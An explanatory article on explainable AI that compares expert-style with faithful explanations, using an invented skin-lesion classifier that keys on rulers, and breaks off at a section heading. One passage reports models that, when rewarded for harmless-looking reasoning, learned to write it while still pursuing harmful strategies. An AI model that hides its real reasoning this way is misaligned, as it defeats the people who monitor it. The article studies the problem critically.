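# Explanations that imitate expert reasoning and explanations faithful to the model

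## What the two kinds of explanation are

Explainable AI is the area of machine learning research that studies how to explain an AI system's outputs to people. There are two kinds of explanation. An expert-style explanation justifies an output as a doctor or other expert in the field would. A faithful explanation describes what in the system produced the output. One explanation could be both if the system worked the way experts do, but many systems don't, and readers usually can't tell from the explanation alone which kind it is.

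### One mole, two explanations

In an invented example, a clinic uses a classifier, a program that scores each photograph of a skin lesion for how likely it is to show melanoma. A nurse photographs a patient's brown mole with a surgical ruler beside it, and the classifier returns a score of 0.91, far above the clinic's threshold. Most of that score is due to the ruler. With the ruler painted out, the same mole scores 0.30, and the clinic would send the patient home.

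Now attach an explanation. One version reads "asymmetrical lesion with an irregular border". Another reads "ruler at the edge of the photograph".

The dermatologist can look at the mole and check the asymmetry and border for herself, since they are the A and B of the ABCD rule, a checklist for recognising melanoma. But an explanation that cites them doesn't help her judge how far to trust the score. She will probably treat the classifier as a second observer who noticed the same features she did. The ruler is in the picture only because somebody at the clinic was worried enough to measure the mole, so the 0.91 score mostly reflects that worry. An explanation that cites the ruler contains nothing about the patient's skin, but it gives her a good reason to disregard the score or retake the photograph without the ruler.

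An engineer who maintains the classifier can't use an explanation that cites asymmetry and border, and may lose a week studying how the program handles lesion edges. The ruler explanation locates the fault, so the engineer can start on a remedy, such as cropping rulers out of the training photographs. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration but give their own views, describe this difference in *Evaluating Explainability*. Developers want a causal account that helps them debug, and clinicians want to know whether they can rely on the output. In this case the ruler explanation meets both needs, even though it sounds like nonsense in a consulting room.

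Real cases come close to this one. As Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO*, clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers are correlated with malignancy in the photographs that engineers train on. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *DermArtifactDB*, found ruler markings in 20.3% of 19,000 images from ISIC-2019, a widely used public collection. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a classifier that was already on the market. They digitally added scale bars of six designs to images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the classifier correctly identified 87.9% of the benign moles. With four of the six designs, that figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%, so under the worst bar the classifier called every benign mole a melanoma. The share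 of melanomas it caught did not change significantly.

### The systems and the forms their explanations take

The classifier in the example is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic steps that turns a photograph's pixel values into a score. Nobody writes the rules it follows. During training, a computer runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the scores match the labels well. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* that this makes explanation hard because different rules can lead to the same output. A network that tells zebras from salmon may have learned to recognize stripes and gills, or savannas and rivers, and correct answers alone do not reveal which.

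A heat map is an attempt to show what a model used. It is an overlay that colours the regions of an image that, according to some method, influenced the output. Attia and Mukherjee stress that, because the method works on the model, the map describes what that particular model used, not where a clinician would look. A good heat map of the clinic's photograph would highlight the ruler.

Most heat maps are post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the decision. A paragraph that a second program writes about a finished diagnosis is also post hoc. A concept model, by contrast, first scores features that experts name (asymmetry 0.8, border irregularity 0.7) and then computes the melanoma score from those numbers, so the feature scores are part of the decision as well as an explanation of it.

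Language models are neural networks that output text one piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model typically writes that it needs the third side, works out √(25 + 144) = 13, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. This working may be a record of the computation, but the model generates it the same way as any other text, and the answer may rest on something the working leaves out. A chain of thought isn't post hoc in its timing, since it comes before the answer, but that alone doesn't make it faithful.

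### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. Most later work uses these definitions from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which adopted them from earlier authors and argued for keeping the two strictly apart.

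Plausibility therefore depends on the reader, while faithfulness does not. The explanation "ruler at the edge of the photograph" will seem absurd to a dermatologist, but an engineer who knows the scale-bar results will see the ruler as the obvious cause.

Terms vary, so anyone commissioning an explanation should ask what the supplier means by them. Lago and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness. They measure plausibility by how well a heat map overlaps with the region an expert marked. This overlap is a proxy for how convincing a reader finds the explanation, and the two can differ.

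Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a design in which an extra component writes a sentence about each decision, and engineers train that component on explanations written by people. They conclude that plausibility dominates in such a design and that nothing guarantees faithfulness. At the clinic, the training texts would be dermatologists' notes, which do not give a ruler as a reason for diagnosing melanoma. The component learns to write sentences that resemble the notes, but nobody compares those sentences with what the classifier computed. Given the photograph with the ruler, the component writes "asymmetrical lesion with an irregular border", and it might well write the same if engineers swapped in a classifier that ignored borders.

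They are hardly more lenient towards designs with the explanation built in, such as concept models. They treat the claim that such a model is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim that has to be tested.

Since the two properties are independent, an explanation can have both, either one, or neither:

| | Plausible to a dermatologist | Not plausible to a dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The classifier relies on the irregular border, and the heat map covers the border. | The classifier relies on the ruler, and the explanation names the ruler. |
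| **Not faithful** | The classifier relies on the ruler, and the explanation names asymmetry and border. | The classifier relies on the ruler, and the heat map covers stray patches of healthy skin. |

An explanation can be both faithful and plausible only if the model itself works in a way that experts recognise. No method can produce such an explanation for a classifier that relies on rulers in its images.

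Lago and colleagues give an example of a faithful explanation that convinces nobody. A classifier might separate sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the scan. A heat map highlighting this information would miss every tumour outline, but it would accurately describe a flawed model.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented one case to illustrate both unfaithful combinations. In it, a heat map marks random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the maps with content words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when it is right, and their decisions improve. Yet none of the maps reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can therefore be useful without being at all faithful, and better decisions by its users are not evidence that it is faithful.

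The two combinations in the right-hand column look much alike, which matters to the engineer because an explanation that seems unreasonable may be the fault of the model or of the method that produced the explanation. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, repeats this warning from earlier work. Attia and Mukherjee ran into the problem with actual rulers. One of their heat-map methods responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges, so it tends to highlight rulers, which are full of them. Before using the maps, they blanked out the corner of each map where the ruler usually appears, and left the photographs unchanged. A highlighted ruler is therefore grounds for suspecting the classifier, but it takes a test to confirm the suspicion.

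### Whether the answer is right is a separate matter

The asymmetry explanation is still unfaithful even if the mole is asymmetrical and a biopsy finds melanoma, as the classifier predicted. A dermatologist can look at the mole to check whether it is asymmetrical, but that won't show whether the classifier scored it 0.91 for that reason, which is a claim about the program. If the biopsy found a harmless mole instead, the assessment of both explanations would be the same.

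In a later definition, which Rizzo and colleagues quote, Jacovi and Goldberg state that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. They also want explanation methods to work on wrong answers just as they do on right ones. They argue that judging faithfulness against the correct answer brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done. They would also exclude human opinions of an explanation's quality from the assessment, both for this reason and because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model and not need one. Barez and colleagues similarly allow that a faithful chain of thought may contain bad logic, because the model's own reasoning may have been bad.

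### Faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation only approximates the model's computation, so it loses information that will matter for some inputs. Researchers can therefore nearly always find a counterexample that disproves a method, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field was spending too much effort looking for them. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. For example, if a heat-map method reflected how the clinic's classifier works well on clean photographs of moles but badly on photographs with hair across them, the clinic could still use it on the clean ones.

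Explanations of a single output can also be more or less faithful. Suppose the 0.91 depends heavily on the ruler, somewhat on the border, and slightly on the skin tone around the mole. "Ruler" omits two of these factors but is still far more faithful than "asymmetry", and "mostly the ruler, partly the border" is more faithful still. Barez and colleagues would accept minor omissions, since a chain of thought need not state every internal computation if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate.

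The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because an explanation like "ruler" can be read as two different claims. It could mean that the score would drop without the ruler, or that the ruler alone is enough for a high score. For the clinic's classifier, the first claim is true but the second may well be false, since a ruler on bare skin might score close to zero. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that accepted measures based on these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They attribute this to the faithfulness requirement being incomplete until someone specifies the claim, and they think the intended use should determine that claim. A supplier who reports that an explanation is "faithful" therefore tells the buyer little unless the supplier also reports which claim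 about the model was tested.

### Why so much of the evidence is medical

Medicine has written schemes for justifying a diagnosis. For skin lesions, the review *Diagnostics Using Non-Invasive Technologies in Dermatological Oncology* includes the ABCD rule, the Menzies method, and the seven-point and three-point checklists. Researchers can score an explanation by how closely it matches such a scheme, but the schemes also make expert-style explanations easy to imitate.

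Errors in either direction can also harm patients. A missed melanoma can kill, and a false alarm means a biopsy and a scar. Clinicians remain responsible for the decision, since the great majority of AI models in healthcare only assist a human, as Lago and colleagues note. A model's effect therefore depends on how a doctor interprets its output. An explanation can change that interpretation, for better or worse, and researchers can measure the change.

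Medical researchers seem unusually willing to trust a model's written reasoning. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, or about 22%, a central claim depended on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model reached its answer. Among the medical papers, the share was nearly double, at 14 of 35, or 40%, though that is a small sample.

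## Deciding which kind a use requires

Anyone choosing between the two kinds of explanation can start with what the reader will do next. Whether an explanation of the clinic's 0.91 should be about the mole or about the classifier depends on that.

| Use | What the explanation has to be | What goes wrong with the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a model | Faithful | An expert-style explanation sends the engineer after the wrong fault. |
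| Checking one case at the bedside | Checkable against the patient, and also faithful if the clinician uses it to decide how far to trust the score | With an unfaithful explanation, the clinician may count the score as independent evidence when it isn't. With a faithful one in technical terms, she may have nothing to check. |
| Teaching | Expert-style and medically correct | A faithful account teaches the program's quirks. |
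| Justifying a decision to a patient | Expert-style, with the reasons the clinician acted on, and faithful in anything it states about the program | The patient consents for reasons that played no part, or hears about software and gets no medical reason. |
| Contesting a decision | Faithful, with no important factor left out | The person disputes a reason that had no effect on the outcome. |

### The five uses

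Fault-finding is the easiest use to decide, because it requires an explanation faithful to the model. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign. If the car's written reasoning is "no obstacles ahead", the engineers will look for a detection failure when the error was in classification.

A buyer who wants a tool for finding a model's faults can still choose it by the wrong measure. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, built a classifier of handwritten digits so simple that anyone can see exactly how much each pixel contributes to a score. They then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that it contributed more than any other. This raised the scores of all ten digits equally, so the classifier's answers and its 79.51% accuracy did not change. They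 scored the explanations with the Pointing Game, a popular measure of whether the highest-rated pixel lies inside the area that people have marked as the object. The score fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was exact both times. A minor objection is that the changed weights do not affect which digit the classifier chooses, but a heat map that correctly highlighted the clinic's ruler would fail the Pointing Game in the same way. Wang and Wang conclude that a mismatch with expert knowledge should count against the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches.

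Expert knowledge is still useful for finding a model's faults, as a standard to compare a faithful explanation with. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, start from critical symptoms, which clinicians treat as enough on their own for a positive diagnosis. For a patient who has one, they search for a set of the patient's other features that would by itself guarantee the same output. If they find such a set, the model could have reached the diagnosis without the symptom, and they count the case as misaligned even though the diagnosis is right. This test is strict, since a model with two medically sound routes to one diagnosis would fail it. They define the method for lists of yes-or-no features, so it would not apply directly to photographs.

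During a consultation, an expert-style explanation adds little by itself. The dermatologist will easily spot a false claim about asymmetry, and she could have seen a true one herself. But the model's score of 0.91 reflects the presence of a ruler, which someone used because the lesion already looked worrying. If she adds the score to her own impression as independent evidence, she counts that worry twice. To avoid this, she needs to know about the ruler in a form she can take in during the consultation, and a table of pixel weights wouldn't give her this even though it would be faithful to the model.

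In teaching, an explanation has to give students reasons they can apply to other moles, with or without the program. A student who learns that a classifier treats rulers as a sign of melanoma has learned how the classifier works, but nothing useful about skin. The exception is a lesson about the model itself. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) lists new insight into what a system has learned from data among the possible benefits of explanation. If a classifier had picked up a sign of melanoma that dermatologists don't know, an explanation in textbook terms would hide it.

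Amann and colleagues also mention that explanations may help clinicians tell patients why a system recommended a course of action. Suppose the dermatologist recommends a biopsy. If she based her decision on the asymmetry and border she saw, she can honestly give those as her reasons. If she saw nothing unusual and is acting on the score, she should tell the patient that, along with how often the program is right. If she instead repeated the program's expert-style paragraph, the patient would be consenting on false grounds.

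Faithfulness matters most when someone contests a decision, because the other side may gain from a misleading explanation. Suppose an insurer's program refuses to pay for a biopsy mostly because of the patient's postcode, but the insurer's letter gives the reason as "no features suggestive of melanoma". The patient pays a second dermatologist to dispute the features, and the postcode never comes up. Researchers call it fairwashing when a misleading explanation conceals an unfair model. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which such explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. Amann and colleagues warn that a misleading explanation can reflect the decision process with high accuracy and still omit part of it, so a good average score for faithfulness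 is not enough. The patient needs to know whether the disputed factor made a difference. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the decision, can show this directly, although Amann and colleagues note that finding useful ones can be difficult and expensive.

### Expert systems posed the same choice

Programmers of medical software ran into this problem in the 1970s. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, was an expert system, meaning that it applied if-then rules its builders had obtained from specialists. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues thought experts would accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions. A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to find out why it needed a piece of information, and see the rule it was trying to apply.

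William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, gives an example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The doctor could type WHY repeatedly to follow the chain of rules behind the question. The answer would help settle whether the patient was immunosuppressed, which would help settle whether the patient had received corticosteroids, which bore on which bacteria might be causing the meningitis. These were the rules the program was running, so they explained the program about as faithfully as anyone could ask.

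Clancey then tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and was surprised at how little the explanations helped them. One rule excluded tetracycline, an antibiotic, for children under 8. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained none of this reasoning. The doctors didn't need it, because the steps between the child's age and the advice are the same for every child.

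The order of the questions was a worse problem, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. The faithful answer to "why ask about alcoholism before steroids?" could therefore be that someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. A student might mistake that order for medical strategy.

Clancey wrote a demonstration program that supplied the missing rationale. It restated the findings in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection: an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one bacterium, the program explained that alcoholic patients can draw organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their defences are weak. Clancey considered building such steps into the diagnostic rules, but noted that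 doctors often can't confirm them in a patient and work them out from the diagnosis afterwards. Even in a program made of readable rules, a good medical rationale was different from an efficient way to reach a diagnosis.

In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of these rationales as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he called them post hoc design rationales, which help people interpret why somebody wrote a rule and improve the rule, but don't prove it correct.

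Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could only list its steps, including bookkeeping such as adding a condition to a list named "reasons of reduction", so Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. He compared the program's limitation to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

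The obvious remedy was to attach a prepared English sentence to each step of the program. Swartout objected that programmers can change the code and the sentences independently, so it is hard to guarantee that the two agree. The same objection applies to a neural network with a separate component that writes the reasons.

His own system, XPLAIN, wrote the dosing program from medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has some factor that worsens its harmful effects. As it wrote, it recorded the fact and principle behind each step, and it drew its justifications from that record. This looks like the best answer of the period, because the justification was medical and was also the reason the step was in the program. But the method only works when the code is derived from the medical reasons, and a classifier that gets its weights from training has no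 such record.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, instead proposed that a separate problem-solving process construct the explanation. They considered existing explanations little more than traces, far more suitable for engineers maintaining a system than for its users. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the program's "line of reasoning" from the "line of explanation", which connects selected elements of that reasoning in a plausible way and can add outside information. He suggested that if a program's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer could substitute one that is easier to understand.

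That openly trades faithfulness for plausibility. The trade suits a student, but a doctor deciding whether to trust the program would be judging a method the program did not use. Today's expert-style explanations make the same trade, often without anyone saying so.

### What an imitation of an expert copies

Wick defended reconstruction partly by arguing that human experts do it too. He cites Ericsson and Simon (1984), psychologists who studied when verbal reports are good evidence of thinking. They put more trust in what people say while doing a task than in explanations given afterwards. By then, as Wick describes it, the expert has forgotten much of the detail and fills the gaps with related knowledge, such as textbook material.

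Nisbett and Wilson, in *Telling more than we can know* (1977), found that people often give plausible but wrong reasons for their own choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

Physicians, too, very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed when Clancey and his colleagues asked them to, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. In Clancey's account, meningitis experts rely mostly on weak associations between findings and conclusions, and use causal arguments later to prove a diagnosis or explain an odd symptom. Sonna and Grastien likewise describe clinical reasoning as a mix of intuitive pattern recognition and structured analysis.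 A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and then write "asymmetry, irregular border" in the notes.

A model trained on those notes learns to produce the written justification. It can't learn the act of recognition from them, because the notes don't contain it. This weakens a common argument for such systems. Barez and colleagues describe diagnostic systems whose designers reported them to be more interpretable because the written reasoning follows established medical knowledge. That is evidence about the writing, but it doesn't show that the model reasons like a doctor. The notes may not be a good record of how the doctor reasoned either.

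The notes can still be useful. If a doctor writes "irregular border", a colleague can check whether the border is irregular, regardless of how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

### Arguments over expert-style explanation

The best argument for expert-style explanation is that a justification can be checked against the case no matter what produced it. Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a diagnosis from similar training cases and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, yet it helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Wick saw a related use in programs that learn their own rules, where trying to justify a learned rule might reveal exceptions that the learning process had missed. But Barez and colleagues also warn that such explanations can lead to too much trust and mask systematic errors. A doctor can check only what is in the explanation.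 If it gives an irregular border as the reason for a diagnosis but the model relied on a ruler in the image, she can confirm the border in fifty patients without learning about the ruler.

Clinicians ask for explanations that make sense to them. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. Twelve of the 14 mentioned alignment with their own thinking as a source of trust. One senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them rethink, which is good if the prediction is right but dangerous if it is wrong.

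The interviewers also showed the participants two patients with explanations from two different methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while none of the other method's factors did. The disagreement didn't trouble the clinicians much, as long as the prediction was accurate. Six of them said they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But every prediction in the exercise was correct, so the study can't show how they would respond to a convincing explanation of a wrong one. None of them had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work. Two participants thought junior staff would need explanations most, and junior staff are also the least equipped to notice a bad one.

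Another argument comes from how people explain things to each other. Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from the social sciences and concluded that people pick a few causes, fit them to the listener, and usually answer a contrastive question, why this happened and not that. Designers should take this seriously, but it concerns the form of an explanation, and a faithful explanation can have that form. For example, "The score would be 0.30 without the ruler" is short, contrastive and true of the classifier.

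Jin and colleagues make the most detailed case against the common practice of choosing explanation methods by plausibility. They cite a review of 312 papers that proposed new methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, the most for any of the review's twelve criteria. In a separate study, 8 of 25 machine learning practitioners chose a method by how plausible its explanations were.

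They assume for the sake of argument that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, then consider the reasons people give for also wanting them to be plausible. People can understand an explanation without finding it plausible, as with the ruler. Similarity to human reasons is a poor standard because people and machines decide differently. Training on plausible explanations may lead a model to learn better features, but this improves the model without making the explanation method better at revealing what the model does. Plausible explanations would indicate good predictions only if designers enforced that connection, which they generally don't.

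Jin and colleagues' argument about trust matters most when doctors are treating patients. A plausible explanation makes people more willing to accept an answer, even a wrong one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier is right in 90 of 100 cases on a yes-or-no task and a doctor is right in 85. If every explanation convinces the doctor, she accepts every answer and gets 90 right, the same as the classifier alone. To do better, she has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, and explanations that are equally convincing in both cases don't help her do that. Jin and colleagues prove two theorems about when a person and an AI system together can outperform either alone, and conclude that pursuing plausibility to gain trust hinders this. Trials are needed to measure how often real readers are misled.

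They give plausibility one role, which is to warn readers of wrong answers. This works if explanations look reasonable when the answer is right and odd when it is wrong, as with the ruler explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heat map, which marks content words only when the model is correct, would give the same warning despite being entirely unfaithful, so the proposal depends on the assumption that the explanations are faithful.

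### Simpler models, validation and idealisation

Rudin (2019) would avoid the choice. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, since one that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. For high-stakes decisions, she therefore recommends models simple enough to be their own explanation, and she disputes that such models must be less accurate.

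This is persuasive for tables of meaningful items, such as age and blood pressure, but harder to apply to photographs. Amann and colleagues note that even regression models and decision trees are interpretable only when their complexity and the number and type of their inputs are limited. Barez and colleagues report that language models built to be easier to inspect would have to be much larger than ordinary ones to perform as well, which is currently impractical. Concept models are one compromise.

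Others would put the effort into validation, which means testing a system on enough cases, in the right settings, to know how often it is right. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. London argues that if medicine accepts well-tested drugs with unknown mechanisms, it should not insist on explanations at the expense of accuracy. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to reassure anyone properly about an individual decision, and that rigorous validation is a better safeguard.

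The scale bar case partly supports relying on validation instead of explanations, because an experiment exposed the commercial classifier's weakness without one. But someone had to suspect the scale bars first, and a validation set without any would have missed the problem. Faithful explanations can show people what to suspect. Validation also does little for someone contesting a single decision, because a program that is right 95% of the time may still have refused that person for a bad reason.

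A good test result also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the system. Amann and colleagues examined a program that monitors calls to Copenhagen's emergency line for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of arrests, and on past calls the program recognised more of them, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't. This was because they rarely acted adequately on the alerts, even though they knew how well the program had performed. The program gave no reasons or level of confidence, which Amann and colleagues think may have contributed to a lack of trust. It also produced many false alarms, which could explain the result even if the lack of explanations had no effect. So the case is evidence that validation isn't enough to change what people do, but only weak evidence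 that adding explanations would change it.

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends explanations that are not strictly accurate. Scientists learn much from idealised models, such as a gas whose molecules take up no space, and a simplified account of an AI system can provide understanding in the same way. Barez and colleagues draw on this argument when they require only that a chain of thought work as an idealised causal model of the computation.

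This defence works only if the simplification keeps the important causes. "Mostly the ruler" keeps them, but "asymmetry and border" names different causes, so the defence doesn't cover it. Clancey describes a similar case in which medical students long learned that bacteria eat glucose, as a way to remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation. It still helps students remember the right association, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know why the glucose falls. Whether a falsehood is harmless depends on the use, as does the choice between the two kinds of explanation.

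### People rationalise too

Barez and colleagues consider the objection that it is unfair to demand faithful reasons from a machine if doctors reconstruct theirs. Patients, for example, accept "irregular border" as a reason from a dermatologist who in fact went by a general impression. The paper gives three replies, which are not equally strong.

They point out that in critical fields people can check human reasoning against direct evidence, such as official documents and licensing, whereas users of written model reasoning often have no such check. This is true of current practice, but a hospital could audit a model's decisions as thoroughly as it audits a doctor's. Their reply therefore supports some kind of checking, but it doesn't show that the explanation itself must be faithful.

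Barez and colleagues make a better point about training. Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, in a way that separates its stated reasoning from its actual reasoning, whereas people don't normally learn to separate what they say from what they think. The paper cites work by Baker and colleagues in which models rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning learned to write it while still carrying out harmful strategies. Doctors also learn to write notes in approved terms, but medical training has no equivalent to rewarding a model for explanations that experts like, which roughly means adjusting its internal workings thousands of times until it produces them. A convincing explanation is therefore weaker evidence for a buyer the more effort the supplier has put into making explanations convincing.

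The remaining reply is that it would be wrong to inspect people's thoughts at will, while nobody has a similar objection to inspecting a model's internal computation. This justifies asking more of models, but only where inspection is feasible. Barez and colleagues admit that current tools scale poorly to the largest models. The clinic's classifier is easy to inspect, because an engineer can paint the ruler out of the photograph and run the classifier on it again. No equivalent experiment would show why the dermatologist thought the mole looked wrong.

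A flawed classifier can also affect more patients than a flawed dermatologist. A dermatologist with a misleading habit affects her own patients, and a colleague with other habits may catch the mistake. A classifier that relies on rulers does so in every clinic that installs it, so a false account of its reasons can hide the same error in all of them.

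## Writing an explanation in an expert's words after the decision

The easiest way to give a classifier an expert's voice is to leave it as it is and add a second program that writes the reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this order predict-then-explain and writes it as two steps:

ŷ ~ p_θy(ŷ | x), then z ~ p_θz(z | x, ŷ)

The classifier, with weights θy, turns the input x into an answer ŷ. A writer with weights θz then produces the text z from the input and the answer. At the clinic, the writer would receive the photograph and the word "melanoma", but no information about how the classifier got from one to the other. How much the text can reveal about the classifier depends on what else the writer receives and what its builders reward.

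### Training a generator on human explanations

In an early example, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017, *Rationalization*) tried to make a program that plays Frogger explain its moves as a person would. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which gave 225 moves paired with spoken reasons. The researchers generalised these into a grammar and trained a translation network to turn each move, together with the board before and after it, into a sentence. On new examples, the network produced the kind of sentence the grammar specified 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for a baseline that always chose the most common kind.

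Those figures show that the sentences suited the state of the board, but not why the program moved. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that their rationalisations need not represent its decision process. In a second experiment, 53 people watched three robots that behaved identically. One rationalised its moves, one only announced them, and one displayed the numerical values behind them. People found the rationalising robot the most satisfying, and one participant said its remarks let them get into its mind. The remarks were modelled on those of twelve human players, so any insight they gave was into how those players thought.

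*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), a follow-up, considered giving the generator the same limited view of the board that the playing program needed. This rules out reasons based on information the playing program didn't have, but the generator can still use the same squares differently from the playing program.

For images, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a generator that explains which species a bird belongs to. They distinguished "introspection", which describes how a model reaches its output, from "justification", which describes how the visible evidence fits the output, and chose justification as more useful to non-experts. Their generator receives a set of image features from a bird classifier, along with the species. In training, it minimises

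L_R − λ · E[R_D]

L_R is the usual loss for predicting words. It falls as the generator gives a higher probability to each next word of a sentence that a person wrote about the photograph. R_D rewards sentences that distinguish one species from another. It is the probability that a separate program, given only the generated sentence, assigns to the correct species. E averages this reward over sentences the generator might write, and λ sets how much that average counts.

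Neither term measures agreement with the image classifier's computation. The generator receives the classifier's features and could in principle use them as the classifier does, but neither term gives extra reward for doing so. People had written the human sentences as descriptions of the birds, not as explanations.

Radiologists explain their findings in reports, so Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) could collect explanations from 227,827 existing reports for *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*. They extracted 38,003 sentences that link a diagnosis to evidence on the scan, often through phrases such as "compatible with". Their generators receive the classifier's image features, its predictions for all conditions and the name of the diagnosis to explain. A clinician rated the explanations for 50 scans on a scale of 1 to 5. The radiologists' sentences averaged 3.20, and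 those of the three generators averaged 2.60 to 2.90.

Kayser and colleagues let the training signal from the text flow back into the classifier, and argued that this makes the classifier learn features that embed the correct reasoning. It probably makes the classifier keep more of the information that radiologists write about. But the part that computes the diagnosis can still do so without using that information, and training still rewards the text for resembling a radiologist's.

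Training also used the correct diagnoses instead of the classifier's predictions, and the automatic scores covered only diagnoses the classifier got right. When the classifier is wrong, the generator has to justify a label that doesn't fit the scan, which it never did in training. This is hard to fix because nobody can write the true explanation of a classifier's mistake for the generator to learn from.

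The clinic's dermatologists mention borders in their notes on worrying moles, but never rulers. A generator trained on those notes therefore lowers its loss by writing about borders whenever the label is "melanoma", and assigning any probability to the word "ruler" would raise it. The generator may even learn to write "irregular border" when the image contains a ruler. If an engineer then edits the ruler out of the image, the label changes to "benign", and the generator may well describe the same mole as symmetrical with a regular border.

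### Adding a reward for agreement with the classifier

Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, start from the same criticism and add what the training objective lacks. Their system turns each explanation of a chest X-ray into a synthetic image and runs the classifier on it. One loss term penalises differences between the classifier's features for the synthetic image and for the real one. Another penalises the explanation if the classifier's prediction for the synthetic image differs from its original prediction, whether or not the original was right. A third term keeps the wording close to a small bank of clinicians' sentences, with as few as five per diagnosis.

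The idea is sound, but the evidence that it works is weak. To test faithfulness, Rio-Torto and colleagues had another model locate the region each explanation mentions, blanked out that region and counted how often the classifier changed its decision. With the classifier held fixed, adding the two agreement terms changed the rate from 91.95% to 91.48%. A score for naming the same evidence that the classifier had predicted rose from 7.6 to 9.4 out of 100. An older generator trained entirely on human explanations reached 97.63% on the blanking test, but it explained a different classifier, so the results aren't directly comparable. When blanking changes nearly every decision, the test is of little use for distinguishing good explanations from bad ones.

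### Tying the text to where the model looks

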